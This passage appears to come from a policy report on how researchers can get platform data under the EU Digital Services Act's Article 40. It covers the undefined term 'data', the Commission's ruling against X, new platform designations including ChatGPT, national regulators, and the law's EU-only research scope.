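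One weakness is that the law never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier*, summarising Annabell (2026), reports that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such datasets would be enough to study how much people post about an election, but most of the methods in this report need the exact time of each action by each account. For example, a table of posts per hour can't show that twelve accounts reshared something within ten seconds of each other.

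In December 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, issued its first decision that one of them had broken the Digital Services Act. It ruled against X, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's listing could matter for influence campaigns, since OpenAI discovered several of them from what operators typed into ChatGPT. It is unclear whether Article 40 will cover those records, because ChatGPT was listed for its search functions.

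Much of the daily work falls to national regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) introduces a June–July survey of 14 of them and stresses that the Digital Services Act depends on national institutions and their resources. Some regulators are still explaining the system to its intended users. Slovenia's AKOS, for example, scheduled a briefing for researchers on data access for 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, in *AKOS*).

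Article 40 also covers only research on systemic risks to the European Union, including threats to elections. A team that wants to know whether a detector wrongly flags protesters in Nairobi or fans in Manila would find it harder to justify a request.
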